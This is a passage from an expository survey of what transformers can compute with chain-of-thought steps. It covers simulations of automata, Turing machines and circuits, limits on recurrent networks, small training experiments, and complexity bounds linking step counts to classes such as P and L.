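Theorem 1 is a construction, so it shows only that |x| + 1 steps suffice. Reading two input symbols per step roughly halves that number. With f = 1/m, scale invariance gives φ(2 − f, f) = φ_(2m−1) and φ(2, f) = φ_(2m), so two heads can fetch two successive symbols in the same pass. The feedforward block then needs a table with an entry for every state and every pair of symbols. The same method works for any fixed number of symbols with a larger table, but the number of steps remains proportional to n.

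If TC0 ≠ NC1, the TC0 limit also implies that logarithmically many steps are not enough for the cups problem. Theorem 1 leaves open whether a number between logarithmic and linear, such as √n, would be enough.

The doubling method uses extra layers instead of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognise any given regular language on strings of up to n symbols, where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is log₂ n rounded up. This means 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle up to about 262,000. The step-by-step construction handles strings of any length with the same few layers, but it needs about one forward pass per symbol, and each pass has to wait for the one before.

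## Simulating a Turing machine, one machine step per token

A finite automaton's whole memory fits into one token, so the transformer in the previous section could read the automaton's state from the last token it had written. A Turing machine also has tapes, whose contents can grow with every move, and no token from a finite vocabulary can hold a whole tape. The machine can also overwrite its tape cells, while a transformer can only append tokens.

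A transformer could copy out the entire tape after every move, but for a machine that uses s cells this takes about s tokens per move. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reports that a construction by Li and Wang needs at least on the order of s tokens per move. That construction works for networks whose size and precision stay constant as the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs only one token per move, however long the tape is.

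### Recording changes

The transformer writes down only what changes, much as the record of a chess game lists moves rather than positions. A reader can find out what stands on a square by looking for the last move that affected it.

The machine has a read-only input tape, some work tapes, and an output tape. Each token records one move of the machine: the state it enters, the symbol it writes on each work tape and on the output tape, and the direction in which each head moves (+1 for right, −1 for left). There are finitely many such combinations, so the vocabulary is finite. One extra token at the beginning records the initial state, with no movement.

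Theorem 2 concerns any Turing machine that runs for at most t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t(n) grows at most polynomially. For each such machine, some fixed transformer reproduces the run in t(n) intermediate steps and then writes the machine's output, one symbol per token. To choose the next token, a forward pass needs the machine's state, which is in the last token, and the symbol under each tape head, which is harder to find. Given both, the feedforward block can look up the machine's next move in a finite table.

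### Finding the head

A tape head's position is the sum of its moves so far. Attention computes averages, so at position i it averages the moves over the i earlier positions, counting the start token and the input as 0. If the moves add up to h, the result is h/i. Merrill and Sabharwal do not let a position attend to itself, so this average leaves out the current token's move, and the network adds or subtracts 1/i to include it.

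The network now has the head's current position divided by i, and 1/i. Because the layer-norm hash is scale-invariant, it turns this pair into a vector that represents the head's position and doesn't depend on i.

### Finding the latest write

Each earlier token records a step in which the machine wrote a symbol in some cell. To read the cell under the head, attention uses the hash of the current head position as its query. The key for each earlier token is the hash of the cell written at that step. Tokens for steps that wrote in the cell under the head score 1, and all others score less.

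The key has to represent the head's position before the token's move, since the machine writes first and then moves. The published proof uses the position after the move, which pairs each symbol with a neighbouring cell. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) use the position before the move. Their version also works when a token can attend to itself, as in standard transformers.

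If the machine has written in the same cell several times, all those tokens score 1, and saturated attention would average their symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore subtract a small penalty from each score, which shrinks from left to right so that the latest token wins. From position 5 onwards, they base the penalty at position j on the fractions 1/j to 1/(j−3), which attention can compute:

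1/(j−3) − 3/(j−2) + 3/(j−1) − 1/j = 6/(j(j−1)(j−2)(j−3)).

They divide this by 100, which makes it smaller than 1/(2j⁴). The first four positions get fixed penalties of about 1/1000.

The penalty has to be this small because otherwise a recent write in the next cell could outscore an old write in the correct cell. For a cell h ≥ 1, the closest wrong cell scores at least 1/(2(h+1)⁴) below a match. The head starts at cell 0 and moves one cell at a time, so it needs at least h moves before it can write in cell h. Any token that wrote there must therefore come after position h + 1 of the text, which makes its penalty smaller than the gap.

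A cell the machine has never written to is blank. To detect such cells, the attention head also returns the hash of the cell it found, and the network compares this hash with the query. If they differ, the network treats the symbol as a blank. The network reads the input tape much as it did for the finite automaton, using the input head's position instead of the count of symbols read.

### A six-step example

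The following machine counts to three in binary and stops. It keeps the ones digit in cell 0 and the twos digit in cell 1, treats a blank as 0, and needs no input.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0 | 1 | right | check |
| add | 1 | 0 | right | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | add |
| check | 0 | 0 | left | add |
| check | 1 | 1 | left | halt |

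The start token is at position 0 and the token for the initial state at position 1. Each pass writes its token into the next position.

| Position of the pass | Current token | Head on cell | Latest write there | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add, blank, 0 | 0 | none | 0 | check, 1, +1 |
| 2 | check, 1, +1 | 1 | none | 0 | add, 0, −1 |
| 3 | add, 0, −1 | 0 | position 2 | 1 | carry, 0, +1 |
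| 4 | carry, 0, +1 | 1 | position 3 | 0 | add, 1, −1 |
| 5 | add, 1, −1 | 0 | position 4 | 0 | check, 1, +1 |
| 6 | check, 1, +1 | 1 | position 5 | 1 | halt, 1, −1 |

At position 5, the moves at the five earlier positions are 0, 0, +1, −1 and +1, so their average is 1/5. The current token's move is −1, and subtracting 1/5 from that average gives 0, so the head is on cell 0.

Three earlier tokens match that cell. The initial one counts as writing a blank, the one at position 2 wrote a 1, and the one at position 4 wrote a 0. The token at position 3 wrote in cell 1 and scores only about 0.71. The penalty breaks the tie between the three matches, so attention picks position 4 and returns 0 instead of a mixture of their symbols. When the machine reads a 0 in the state "add", it writes a 1, moves right and enters "check", and the next token records this step.

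### From machine time to written steps

For a yes-or-no problem the machine's output is a single symbol, so Theorem 2 gives

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

A transformer with linearly many chain-of-thought steps can therefore recognize more than the regular languages. A counter machine is a finite automaton with a few whole-number counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero as it reads each symbol. It can recognize non-regular languages, such as the strings made of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. A Turing machine can do the same in linear time by using the position of a work-tape head as a counter.

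Quadratically many steps are enough to answer the question about one-way roads, which a single pass cannot answer unless TC0 = NL. Depth-first search follows roads until it reaches a dead end, then backs up and tries the next unexplored road. This takes time proportional to the input length n on a machine that can jump to any memory cell, but about n² on a Turing machine, which has to move its head one cell at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that transformers may need fewer steps.

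Polynomially many steps are enough to solve every problem in P. These include the two P-complete problems described earlier, on linear equations and if-then rules, and a third that Merrill and Sabharwal mention, deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. The exponent of the polynomial depends on the problem.

### The cost of using a tape

One token per move is efficient only if the Turing machine is efficient. Textbook algorithms assume random access, where a program can read or change any memory cell in a single operation. Simulating t such operations on a Turing machine can take on the order of t² moves, and therefore as many tokens.

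In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by simulating random-access memory directly. In their simplest construction, the transformer records each change to memory as a short block of tokens that gives an address and a value in binary. To read an address, attention finds the latest block that contains it. This is the same lookup as for a tape, except that the program supplies the address, so the network doesn't have to add up moves. If t is polynomial in n, each operation takes on the order of log n tokens, or (log n)² if the program uses multiplication or division. Depth-first search would then take roughly n log n tokens instead of n².

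Li and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for networks whose vectors grow slightly with the length of the text, for transformers with an added recurrent layer, and for transformers that pass on vectors as well as tokens. They leave open whether a standard transformer of fixed width can achieve the same bounds.

A record of changes keeps growing even when the machine reuses the same few cells. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyse a remedy that others had proposed. The model periodically writes a summary containing the tape contents, the state and the head positions, then continues from that summary alone. Summarizing too often increases the total number of tokens, while summarizing too rarely makes the text between summaries long. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore make the length of the text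 after each summary proportional to the length of that summary. The total number of tokens then stays proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length, and the text the model has to read at any moment stays proportional to the amount of tape used. They also wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into transformers, and checked its results on random machines.

### The original construction

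The idea comes from *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), whose construction adds up the head's moves to find its position and looks for its last visit to the same cell. The model has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the tokens. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The first decoder layer applies the machine's rules, the second computes the head's position, and the third fetches the symbol that the machine will read next.

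The position vectors in this model contain the numbers n, 1/n and 1/n² for position n. Without positional terms, the network responds only to the proportions of the letters, so it cannot distinguish aabb from aaabbb or determine whether the number of a's is even. The model also uses an unusual attention score, minus the absolute value of the dot product of query and key, so the best match is the key whose dot product with the query is closest to zero.

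Pérez and colleagues let the network calculate with exact fractions of any size. They needed this because Turing completeness puts no limit on how long the machine may run, so positions can become arbitrarily large. An earlier version of their work, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), explains that fixed precision allows only finitely many position vectors, so adding them to the tokens merely enlarges the alphabet, and the network is no longer Turing complete. If the running time is limited to T(n), far less precision is enough. Strobl and colleagues cite a corollary that the simulation then takes intermediate steps proportional to T(n) and bits of precision proportional to log T(n).

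Merrill and Sabharwal removed the encoder, the special positional terms and the unusual scores. The layer-norm hash makes the unbounded term n unnecessary, so the construction also works with layer normalisation, which Pérez and colleagues had left out. But their proof needs the two small changes to the standard architecture mentioned earlier.

### Recurrent networks, which cannot look back

A recurrent network reads its text one token at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size. It can access earlier tokens only through what that state retains. Recurrent designs such as Mamba have become popular again because their memory use does not grow with the length of the text, whereas a transformer stores keys and values for every token.

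Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) proved in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* that intermediate steps do not make up for a recurrent network's inability to look up earlier tokens. One of their tasks is to read a text of n tokens and then name the token at a given position, and another is to recall which token followed a given one. Transformers of constant size can solve both, but a recurrent network whose memory grows more slowly than n fails on long enough texts, no matter how many intermediate steps it takes.

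Suppose Alice runs the network on the text and sends only its final state to Bob. Bob feeds in the question and lets the network write its chain of thought and its answer. If the network always answers correctly, Bob can recover the whole text by asking about each position, starting from the same state each time. The state must therefore contain about n bits of information. Intermediate steps can't make up for a smaller state, because the network computes them from that state, which has already lost some of the text.

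The same limit applies to deciding whether a network of two-way roads is a tree, meaning that exactly one route connects any two junctions, even though this problem doesn't look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues take two hubs and connect each remaining junction to one of them according to a string of bits, which gives two separate stars. They then add a road between neighbouring junctions k and k + 1. The result is a tree only if this road joins the two stars, which happens when bits k and k + 1 differ. The recurrent network reads this road last, so its state has to hold enough information to compare any two neighbouring bits. A transformer can solve the problem by depth-first search in a linear number of steps.

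Wen and colleagues remove the limitation either by letting the recurrent network search its own text for a pattern or by putting a single transformer layer on top of it. In both cases, some network of constant size can simulate any Turing machine that runs in time n^A, for a constant A, with a number of intermediate steps proportional to n^A. This is the same growth rate as in Theorem 2, so a recurrent network with one attention layer is enough to achieve it.

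Small trained models showed a similar pattern. On the tree problem with 16, 32 and 64 junctions, Mamba models with a chain of thought lost accuracy quickly as the graphs grew, and transformers did consistently better. With pattern search, all the models were almost perfect. Wen and colleagues also tested language models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. When they mixed in up to six other paragraphs in random order, the recurrent model lost the most accuracy, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. All the models' results stayed stable when the two relevant paragraphs always came last, so text length alone does not explain the drop.

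By the theorem, recurrent networks can retrieve perfectly only from text whose length is at most proportional to the size of their state, so a large state can be enough for a moderately long text.

Older proofs that recurrent networks are Turing complete allow numbers of unlimited precision. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explains that these networks store the machine's memory in the digits of a number, so the number of bits they need grows in proportion to the number of steps. A transformer keeps the record in its text, and the number of bits it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

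### Models that produce probabilities

The theorems so far concern transformers that accept or reject strings, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings and usually samples its tokens. Nowak and colleagues therefore compare language models with random machines, which also define probability distributions over strings. They let the model write extra symbols for its intermediate steps, then delete these symbols with a simple finite-state procedure. Different chains of thought can lead to the same final string, so the string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it.

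In this setting, intermediate steps can help even finite-state models. Suppose a random machine picks one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tosses it repeatedly, stopping at random. Given only the results, the probability that it picked a particular coin depends on the excess of heads over tails. That excess can grow without limit, so a model with finitely many states cannot always give the right probabilities for the next toss. If the model first samples the name of a coin and writes it down, it can get the probabilities for each toss from that token alone.

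Nowak and colleagues prove the general result for recurrent networks with constant precision. Without intermediate steps, these networks can represent only automata in which the output so far determines the current state, but adding the steps makes them match all probabilistic finite automata, including the coin machine.

The construction of Pérez and colleagues can be adapted to simulate a probabilistic Turing machine. Each token also records enough about the machine's last move for the transformer to reconstruct the tape and compute the probabilities of the next move. With intermediate steps and unlimited precision, transformers can represent exactly the same probability distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines. The precision has to be unlimited because the machine may make any number of moves before it produces its next output symbol.

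## Simulating a Boolean circuit, one gate per token

The symbol a Turing machine reads next depends on where its heads have moved, so a transformer that simulates one has to compute the head positions before it can look up the symbol. In a Boolean circuit, each gate takes its inputs from the same places whatever the input bits are, so the transformer can store the whole wiring diagram in advance.

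Li and colleagues, whose 2024 paper also contains the AC0 limit for a single constant-precision pass, use this to prove their Theorem 3.3. Suppose circuits with T(n) gates solve a problem on inputs of length n, where T(n) grows at most polynomially. Then two-layer transformers with constant precision and vectors of length proportional to log n can solve it by writing T(n) tokens, one per gate. Deeper circuits don't require more layers, because each written value re-enters the network at the first layer.

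### The wiring diagram in the position vectors

The construction numbers the input bits 1 to n and the gates from n + 1 upwards, with every gate after the gates it reads from. The vocabulary is just 0 and 1. The token at position i is the value of gate i, so the pass at position i − 1 must compute that value. The circuit uses only NOT and AND gates, which are enough because x OR y equals NOT (NOT x AND NOT y).

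The position vector at i − 1 contains the position's own address, the addresses of gate i's two inputs, and an entry c that is 0 if gate i is a NOT and 1 if it is an AND. The addresses are written in binary with digits −1 and 1. With k digits per address, the vector has 3k + 6 entries, including a constant and space for the token and the intermediate results. The vectors have to grow with the text because a vector of fixed length and precision can take only finitely many values, so in a long enough text two positions would have the same vector and therefore the same address.

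The first attention layer fetches the value u at one input address and the second fetches the value v at the other. The feedforward block of the second layer then computes

ReLU(1 − u − c) + ReLU(u + v + c − 2).

For a NOT gate, c = 0, so the first term is 1 − u and the second is 0. For an AND gate, c = 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 only if u and v are both 1.

A NOT gate has only one input, so the published proof sets its second input address to 0. No position has that address, so every attention weight would round to zero and the softmax would divide by zero. Listing the gate's single input twice avoids this, and the unused addresses at input positions can point to position 1.

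### Exact lookup with a few bits

The construction uses softmax attention, which normally gives every position some weight, but here rounding removes the unwanted weights. Let B be the largest number the network can represent. Any result above B becomes B, and any result below −B becomes −B.

The attention score adds two terms for each digit of the address, rounding after every addition. The first term is B if the query and the key agree on that digit and −B if they don't. The second is always −B. If all the digits agree, the running total alternates between B and 0 and ends at 0. At the first disagreement, the total drops to −B, and the second term leaves it there because −2B is out of range and rounds to −B. A later agreement raises the total to 0, but the second term then returns it to −B. The right address therefore scores 0 and every other address scores −B, however many digits there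 are.

Suppose the network can represent the multiples of 1/4 from −3.75 to 3.75, which takes five bits. The position with the right address scores 0, and e^0 = 1. The others score −3.75, and e^(−3.75) ≈ 0.02 rounds to 0, so attention puts a weight of exactly 1 on the right position. It never has to average over a long text, which it couldn't do with constant precision.

So this construction depends on the clipping and on the order of the additions, but it doesn't need saturated attention. It also works with layer normalisation if the network represents each entry by four numbers, each 1 or −1, that add up to zero, because normalisation leaves such vectors unchanged.

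### A circuit with five gates

The circuit for (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ needs five gates once NOT and AND gates replace the OR. The input bits are numbered 1 to 3 and the gates 4 to 8. Three binary digits are enough for the addresses, and each position vector has 15 entries. The passes on input 011 are as follows.

| Position of the pass | Gate computed | Addresses fetched | Values fetched | Token written |
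|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 = NOT x₁ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 = NOT x₂ | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 = gate 4 AND gate 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 = NOT gate 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 = gate 7 AND x₃ | 7, 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The last token is the answer. In the final pass, the second attention layer looks up address 3, which is 011 in binary. Against the key at position 3, the running total is 3.75, 0, 3.75, 0, 3.75, 0. Against the key at position 7, which is 111, the first digit differs and the running total is −3.75, −3.75, 0, −3.75, 0, −3.75. On the input 001, the network would output 11100, but every pass would fetch from the same addresses.

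### Why the class is P/poly

With polynomially many steps, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly. They can't solve more, because a polynomial-size circuit can carry out each forward pass, and joining polynomially many such circuits gives another polynomial-size circuit.

The class, P/poly, goes beyond P because the theorem allows a different transformer for every input length. P/poly includes some undecidable problems, and for these no algorithm can choose the right position vectors for every input length.

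Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, by contrast, use one set of weights for all input lengths. Kolaitis and Sengupta emphasise that input length is not a parameter of such a transformer, so polynomially many steps give only P.

The circuit construction also gives P if a single Turing machine must generate the transformer's parameters from n. Li and colleagues describe this uniform version, in which the network can still grow with n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) applies a stricter uniformity requirement to a different construction. A machine with logarithmic memory must be able to generate the network, and only the size of the matrices changes with the length.

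Even with such a rule, the table of position vectors is large. For a circuit with about a million inputs and gates in total, each address has 20 digits and each vector has 66 entries, so the table contains roughly 69 million numbers. It also describes only one circuit, so a different problem needs a different table.

Li and colleagues doubt that this makes the setting unrealistic. Real models have a maximum input length, and in a GPT-style network with a trained vector for each position, longer inputs already require more parameters. But they also point out that such a network can't learn the vectors for positions that never occur in its training data. A construction that stores its program in those vectors therefore gives no reason to expect a trained model to handle longer inputs than it has seen.

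Simulating a Turing machine through circuits also takes more tokens than simulating it directly, because a machine that makes t moves has circuits with about t log t gates, and the direct simulation writes only one token per move.

With wider vectors, of polynomially many entries and logarithmic precision, each step can evaluate an entire TC0 circuit instead of a single gate. The extra width adds no power when any polynomial number of steps is allowed, since the narrow networks already cover P/poly. But for any fixed number of steps n^k, the wider networks solve strictly more problems. Li and colleagues prove this without any unproved assumption, using a counting argument that there are more simple formulas of a slightly larger size than circuits available to the narrow networks.

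The number of written tokens corresponds to the number of gates. In looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, the number of loops corresponds to circuit depth. *To CoT or To Loop* (2025) shows that T(n) loops match threshold circuits of depth T(n) and polynomial size, again with a separate network for each input length.

### Training small transformers with and without steps

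In the circuit value problem, which is P-complete, the circuit is part of the input, so the network has to read the wiring from the text. Li and colleagues included this problem in their 2024 experiments on small transformers, along with iterated squaring and the two problems already described, modular addition and permutations of five objects. In iterated squaring, the network gets a prime p, a number r and a row of squaring symbols, and must repeatedly square r, once for each symbol, keeping only the remainder modulo p.

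The networks had vectors of 512 entries and eight attention heads per layer, and the number of layers varied. Training took a million updates on batches of 64 examples. The experiment compared three ways of training:

- **Direct:** the network learns to give only the answer.
- **With steps:** it learns to write intermediate results before the answer. These are running sums, partial products of the permutations or successive squares. For circuits, the network writes each gate's type, its two input values and its output.
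- **Hint:** it learns to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, but they never become part of the text.

Training with steps gives a network many more correct values to learn from, which could help even if the network gained no computing power. The hint controls for this by supplying those values without lengthening the chain of computation.

The hint always improved on direct training. On the three problems thought to be inherently serial, written steps worked better than either the hint or direct training, and by a wide margin in shallow networks. Networks with steps solved these problems once they had more than a few layers, while networks without steps needed far more layers or failed. On modular addition, the hint was enough for shallow networks at moderate lengths, but steps still helped on long inputs.

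The test required the networks with steps to predict every token of the chain correctly, given the correct tokens before it. This is slightly stricter than checking only the answer, which a network may get right despite a wrong step.

Iterated squaring is weaker evidence about expressivity than it looks. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step, but only for suitable moduli, such as a product of two large primes. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions exactly. With primes this small, the successive squares soon start to repeat, so a network could in principle count the squaring symbols and look up the result in a large table. If a transformer fails without chain-of-thought steps, this therefore shows that the shortcut is hard to learn, not that a single pass cannot express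 it.

### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

A chain of gate values is hard for a person to follow. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied solutions in ordinary mathematical notation. They calculate modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token. Modulo 11, one of their examples runs

1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 1 + 5 × 10 = 1 + 6 = 7.

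If TC0 ≠ NC1, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. Any Boolean formula can be written as an arithmetic expression, since NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes x × y, and x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y). Evaluating Boolean formulas is NC1-complete, so evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard.

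With written steps, five layers of five heads each are enough, and the width doesn't depend on the length of the expression. Each step copies the expression, carrying out only the leftmost operation that is ready. The first two layers keep track of the equals signs so the network can find its place in the previous version of the expression. The third fetches the next five tokens from that version. Together with the current token, these show whether an operation is ready, and a lookup table gives its result. The fourth layer discards all but the leftmost operation, and the fifth copies the remaining tokens, allowing for the ones that have disappeared.

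In the readable format, an expression with m operators and no brackets takes about m² tokens, because each line repeats what is left of the expression. Writing only the result of each operation would take m tokens.

For systems of linear equations, Feng and colleagues prove the same conditional limit on direct answers and construct a four-layer transformer that writes out Gaussian elimination. At each step, the transformer eliminates one variable from all but one of the equations, then writes out the whole updated system.

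Both constructions use softmax attention and log precision. The network stays the same size at every length, but its weights may have to grow polynomially with the maximum length, partly to make attention concentrate on a single position.

Their most general result concerns dynamic programming, a method that breaks a problem into many smaller ones and solves them in order, using the answers already found. A standard example is edit distance, the smallest number of letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. The distance between the first j letters of one string and the first k of the other follows from three earlier entries, (j − 1, k), (j, k − 1) and (j − 1, k − 1). A transformer can write the entries in order, fetching the ones it needs to compute the next, much as in the circuit construction. But here the network uses the current j and k to calculate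 which entries to fetch, so it doesn't need a wiring diagram in its position vectors.

The theorem requires polynomially many entries, each computed from a fixed number of earlier entries and input tokens by functions that a small feedforward network can approximate. It also lets each step output a vector of whole numbers instead of a token from a finite vocabulary, so a step can carry more information than in the other constructions.

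Feng and colleagues trained transformers with vectors of 256 entries on four problems, using a million examples for each level of difficulty:

| Problem | Sizes tested |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 to 6 operators |
| Linear equations | 3 to 5 variables |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 50 to 100 numbers |
| Edit distance | strings averaging 12 to 20 letters |

Three-layer models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect, even on systems of five equations, whose solutions are about 500 tokens long. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, and did worse as the inputs grew. In this experiment, the models that wrote steps generated the entire chain themselves.

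The theorems don't fully explain the gap. They rule out direct answers only at some sufficiently large size, and six operators may be well below it. Feng and colleagues also prove their dynamic programming limit for a different problem, deciding whether a grammar generates a string. Their comparison includes nothing like the hint, so it can't separate the effect of extra computation from that of extra training information.

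Flawed training data only slightly reduced the accuracy of the models with steps. On expressions with ten operators, accuracy fell from 100% to 95.8% when 30% of the intermediate steps were missing and 30% of the rest contained a wrong token. A three-layer model trained on expressions with 1 to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. For that test, Feng and colleagues replaced the usual position vectors with an encoding of the distances between tokens.

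## What a given number of steps cannot compute

To find what a transformer cannot compute in t(n) steps, we can reverse the simulation and have an ordinary Turing machine simulate the transformer. If the simulation stays within some limit on time or memory, the transformer cannot solve any problem that requires a Turing machine to exceed that limit. Merrill and Sabharwal give two such simulations, one designed to save time and the other to save memory. Neither result requires saturated attention or the two architectural changes that the constructions rely on.

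### The time bound: counting attention operations

By Theorem 3, every problem in CoT(t(n)) can be solved in soft time n² + t(n)², meaning that some Turing machine solves it in at most (n² + t(n)²)·(log n)^k moves, for some constant k.

The transformer's weights are the same for every input, so the machine has them built into its rules. For each attention head, it keeps one tape of keys and one tape of values. At position i, it computes the query, key and value, adds the key and value to their tapes, and then reads both tapes from the beginning. At each position j, it computes the score, converts it into a weight, and adds the weighted value to a running total. Saturated attention needs one extra pass to find the highest score. The rest of the layer works on a single vector of fixed length and takes little time.

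In a text of N = n + t(n) tokens, each attention head processes N(N + 1)/2 pairs of positions, or about two million for 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 written steps. Heads and layers multiply the work by a constant. Each pair needs a fixed number of additions and multiplications of numbers with about log N bits, and schoolbook multiplication of such numbers takes about (log N)² moves. The total is therefore N² up to logarithmic factors, and N² = (n + t(n))² is at most 2n² + 2t(n)².

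For linearly many steps, Kolaitis and Sengupta state this bound as quadratic time, but the proof gives it only up to logarithmic factors. Because the machine adds the numbers one after another, it can round after every addition, as hardware does. The time bound therefore covers log-precision floating-point numbers, for which it is still open whether a single pass is limited to TC0.

### The space bound: storing only the tokens

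The tapes of keys and values take up a lot of memory. Theorem 4 shows that a machine can run in memory proportional to t(n) + log n if it stores only the written tokens and recomputes everything else as needed. The tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so t(n) of them take memory proportional to t(n). The input doesn't count toward this total because it stays on a read-only tape.

The last step is to show that one forward pass can run in logarithmic memory. Merrill and Sabharwal get this from the TC0 limit, since TC0 lies inside L, but it can also be shown directly. To compute a position's vector after the last layer, the machine goes through the earlier positions one at a time. For each, it computes the vector after the layer below, adds that position's contribution to a running total, and erases the vector. It computes each of those vectors by the same procedure, one layer down. At any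 moment the machine holds a position counter and a few log-precision numbers for each layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so the total memory is logarithmic.

This machine is extremely slow because each layer multiplies the work by about N, so a 50-layer network takes on the order of N^50 operations per pass. The two theorems don't provide a single machine that is both fast and economical.

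Merrill and Sabharwal thought their space bound was nearly as tight as current knowledge allowed. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved in 1977 that any computation of t moves can be done in memory t/log t. Lowering the space bound below t/log t, or simulating more than about t log t machine moves in t written steps, would have improved on the 1977 theorem. In 2025, however, Ryan Williams reduced the memory to about √(t log t). If t(n) is at least n, combining his theorem with the time bound gives memory t(n) up to logarithmic factors, which almost matches the space bound. His result also removes the old obstacle to a faster simulation, and neither bound now rules out a transformer that simulates nearly t² machine moves in t steps.

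### Polynomially many steps give exactly P

If a Turing machine solves a problem in n^c moves, the simulation solves it with n^c written steps. In the other direction, if a transformer solves a problem with n^c steps and c is at least 1, the time bound gives a Turing machine that solves it in n^(2c) moves, up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds are polynomial, so the problems that transformers can solve with polynomially many steps are exactly those in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

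The match between transformer steps and machine time holds for polynomials as a whole, but not for any particular exponent. Converting a machine that runs in n³ time into a transformer and back gives a machine that runs in n⁶ time. With n² steps, a transformer can solve every problem that takes quadratic time, and the bounds don't rule out that it can also solve some that need close to n⁴ time.

### Logarithmically many steps

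When t(n) is proportional to log n, the space bound is too, so the class lies inside L. Chains this short can't answer the question about one-way roads unless L = NL, or the one about if-then rules unless L = P. Merrill and Sabharwal thought such chains might still solve L-complete problems, such as the question about two-way roads.

The tighter bound of Li and colleagues makes this impossible unless TC0 = L. Their proof works because a circuit can try every chain of logarithmic length at once.

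Suppose the vocabulary has v tokens and the network writes c·log₂ n of them. The number of different strings it could write is

v^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ v),

which is a polynomial in n. The circuit has a separate branch for each string. In the branch for w_1 … w_T, it checks, for every k at once, whether a forward pass on the input followed by w_1 … w_(k−1) really produces w_k. No check has to wait for another, because it takes the earlier tokens from the guessed string instead of computing them. The network is deterministic, so exactly one string passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs the answer that the network gives after that string.

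The circuit runs all the forward passes in parallel, so it is only a few layers of gates deeper than a single pass. If one pass fits in AC0 or TC0, logarithmically many steps do too. For example, with a two-token vocabulary, an input of length 1,000 and ten steps (about log₂ 1,000), the circuit has 1,024 branches, one for each possible sequence of ten tokens. Each branch uses ten forward passes to check its tokens and one to compute the answer, for a total of 11,264 passes.

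With a more realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten steps give 10^50 branches. For a prompt of n = 1,000 tokens, that is roughly n^17, which is still polynomial, but nobody could build a circuit that large. The theorem rules out a benefit that persists as inputs grow without limit, so ten steps may still help a real model with a 1,000-token prompt.

The argument stops working once the number of steps grows a little faster than logarithmically. With (log₂ n)² steps and a vocabulary of two tokens, there are n^(log₂ n) possible strings, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

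### Linearly many steps and the grammar hierarchy

Linguists and computer scientists also classify languages by the grammars that generate them. Each rule in a context-free grammar replaces a single symbol with a string, regardless of the symbols next to it. For example, the rules "S becomes (S)S" and "S becomes nothing" generate all strings of properly nested brackets. In a context-sensitive grammar, a rule may depend on the neighbouring symbols. Every regular language is context-free and, apart from a technicality about the empty string, every context-free language is context-sensitive.

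Kuroda proved in 1964 that the context-sensitive languages are those that a nondeterministic Turing machine, which may guess, recognises with memory proportional to n. By the space bound, a transformer that takes linearly many steps can be simulated in that much memory without guessing, so it recognises only context-sensitive languages. Such transformers almost certainly can't recognise all of them, because some are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and recognising one of those with linearly many steps would show that P = PSPACE.

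The context-free languages lie between the regular and the context-sensitive ones, but they aren't a neat upper or lower bound on what a transformer can recognise with linearly many steps. Linearly many steps are enough for some languages that no context-free grammar generates, such as the strings of a's followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. They are also enough for nested brackets and any other context-free language that a machine with a stack can recognise without guessing. The difficult cases are grammars where the symbols read so far don't determine which rule applies.

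If linearly many steps were enough to recognise every context-free language, then by the time bound a Turing machine could recognise each of them in soft quadratic time. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

### What the matrix multiplication exponent settles about parsing

The best general method for recognising context-free languages goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1975. A parser fills in a table that records, for every stretch of the text, which grammar symbols can generate it. If the grammar has a rule "A becomes BC", then A generates the stretch from i to k whenever some point j splits it into a part that B generates and a part that C generates. Finding such a j for all i and k at once amounts to multiplying two matrices whose entries are true or false. Direct multiplication takes about n³ operations for a text of length n. Valiant showed how to fill in the table in about the time that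 one fast matrix multiplication takes, n^ω, where ω is the smallest exponent that any multiplication method can approach.

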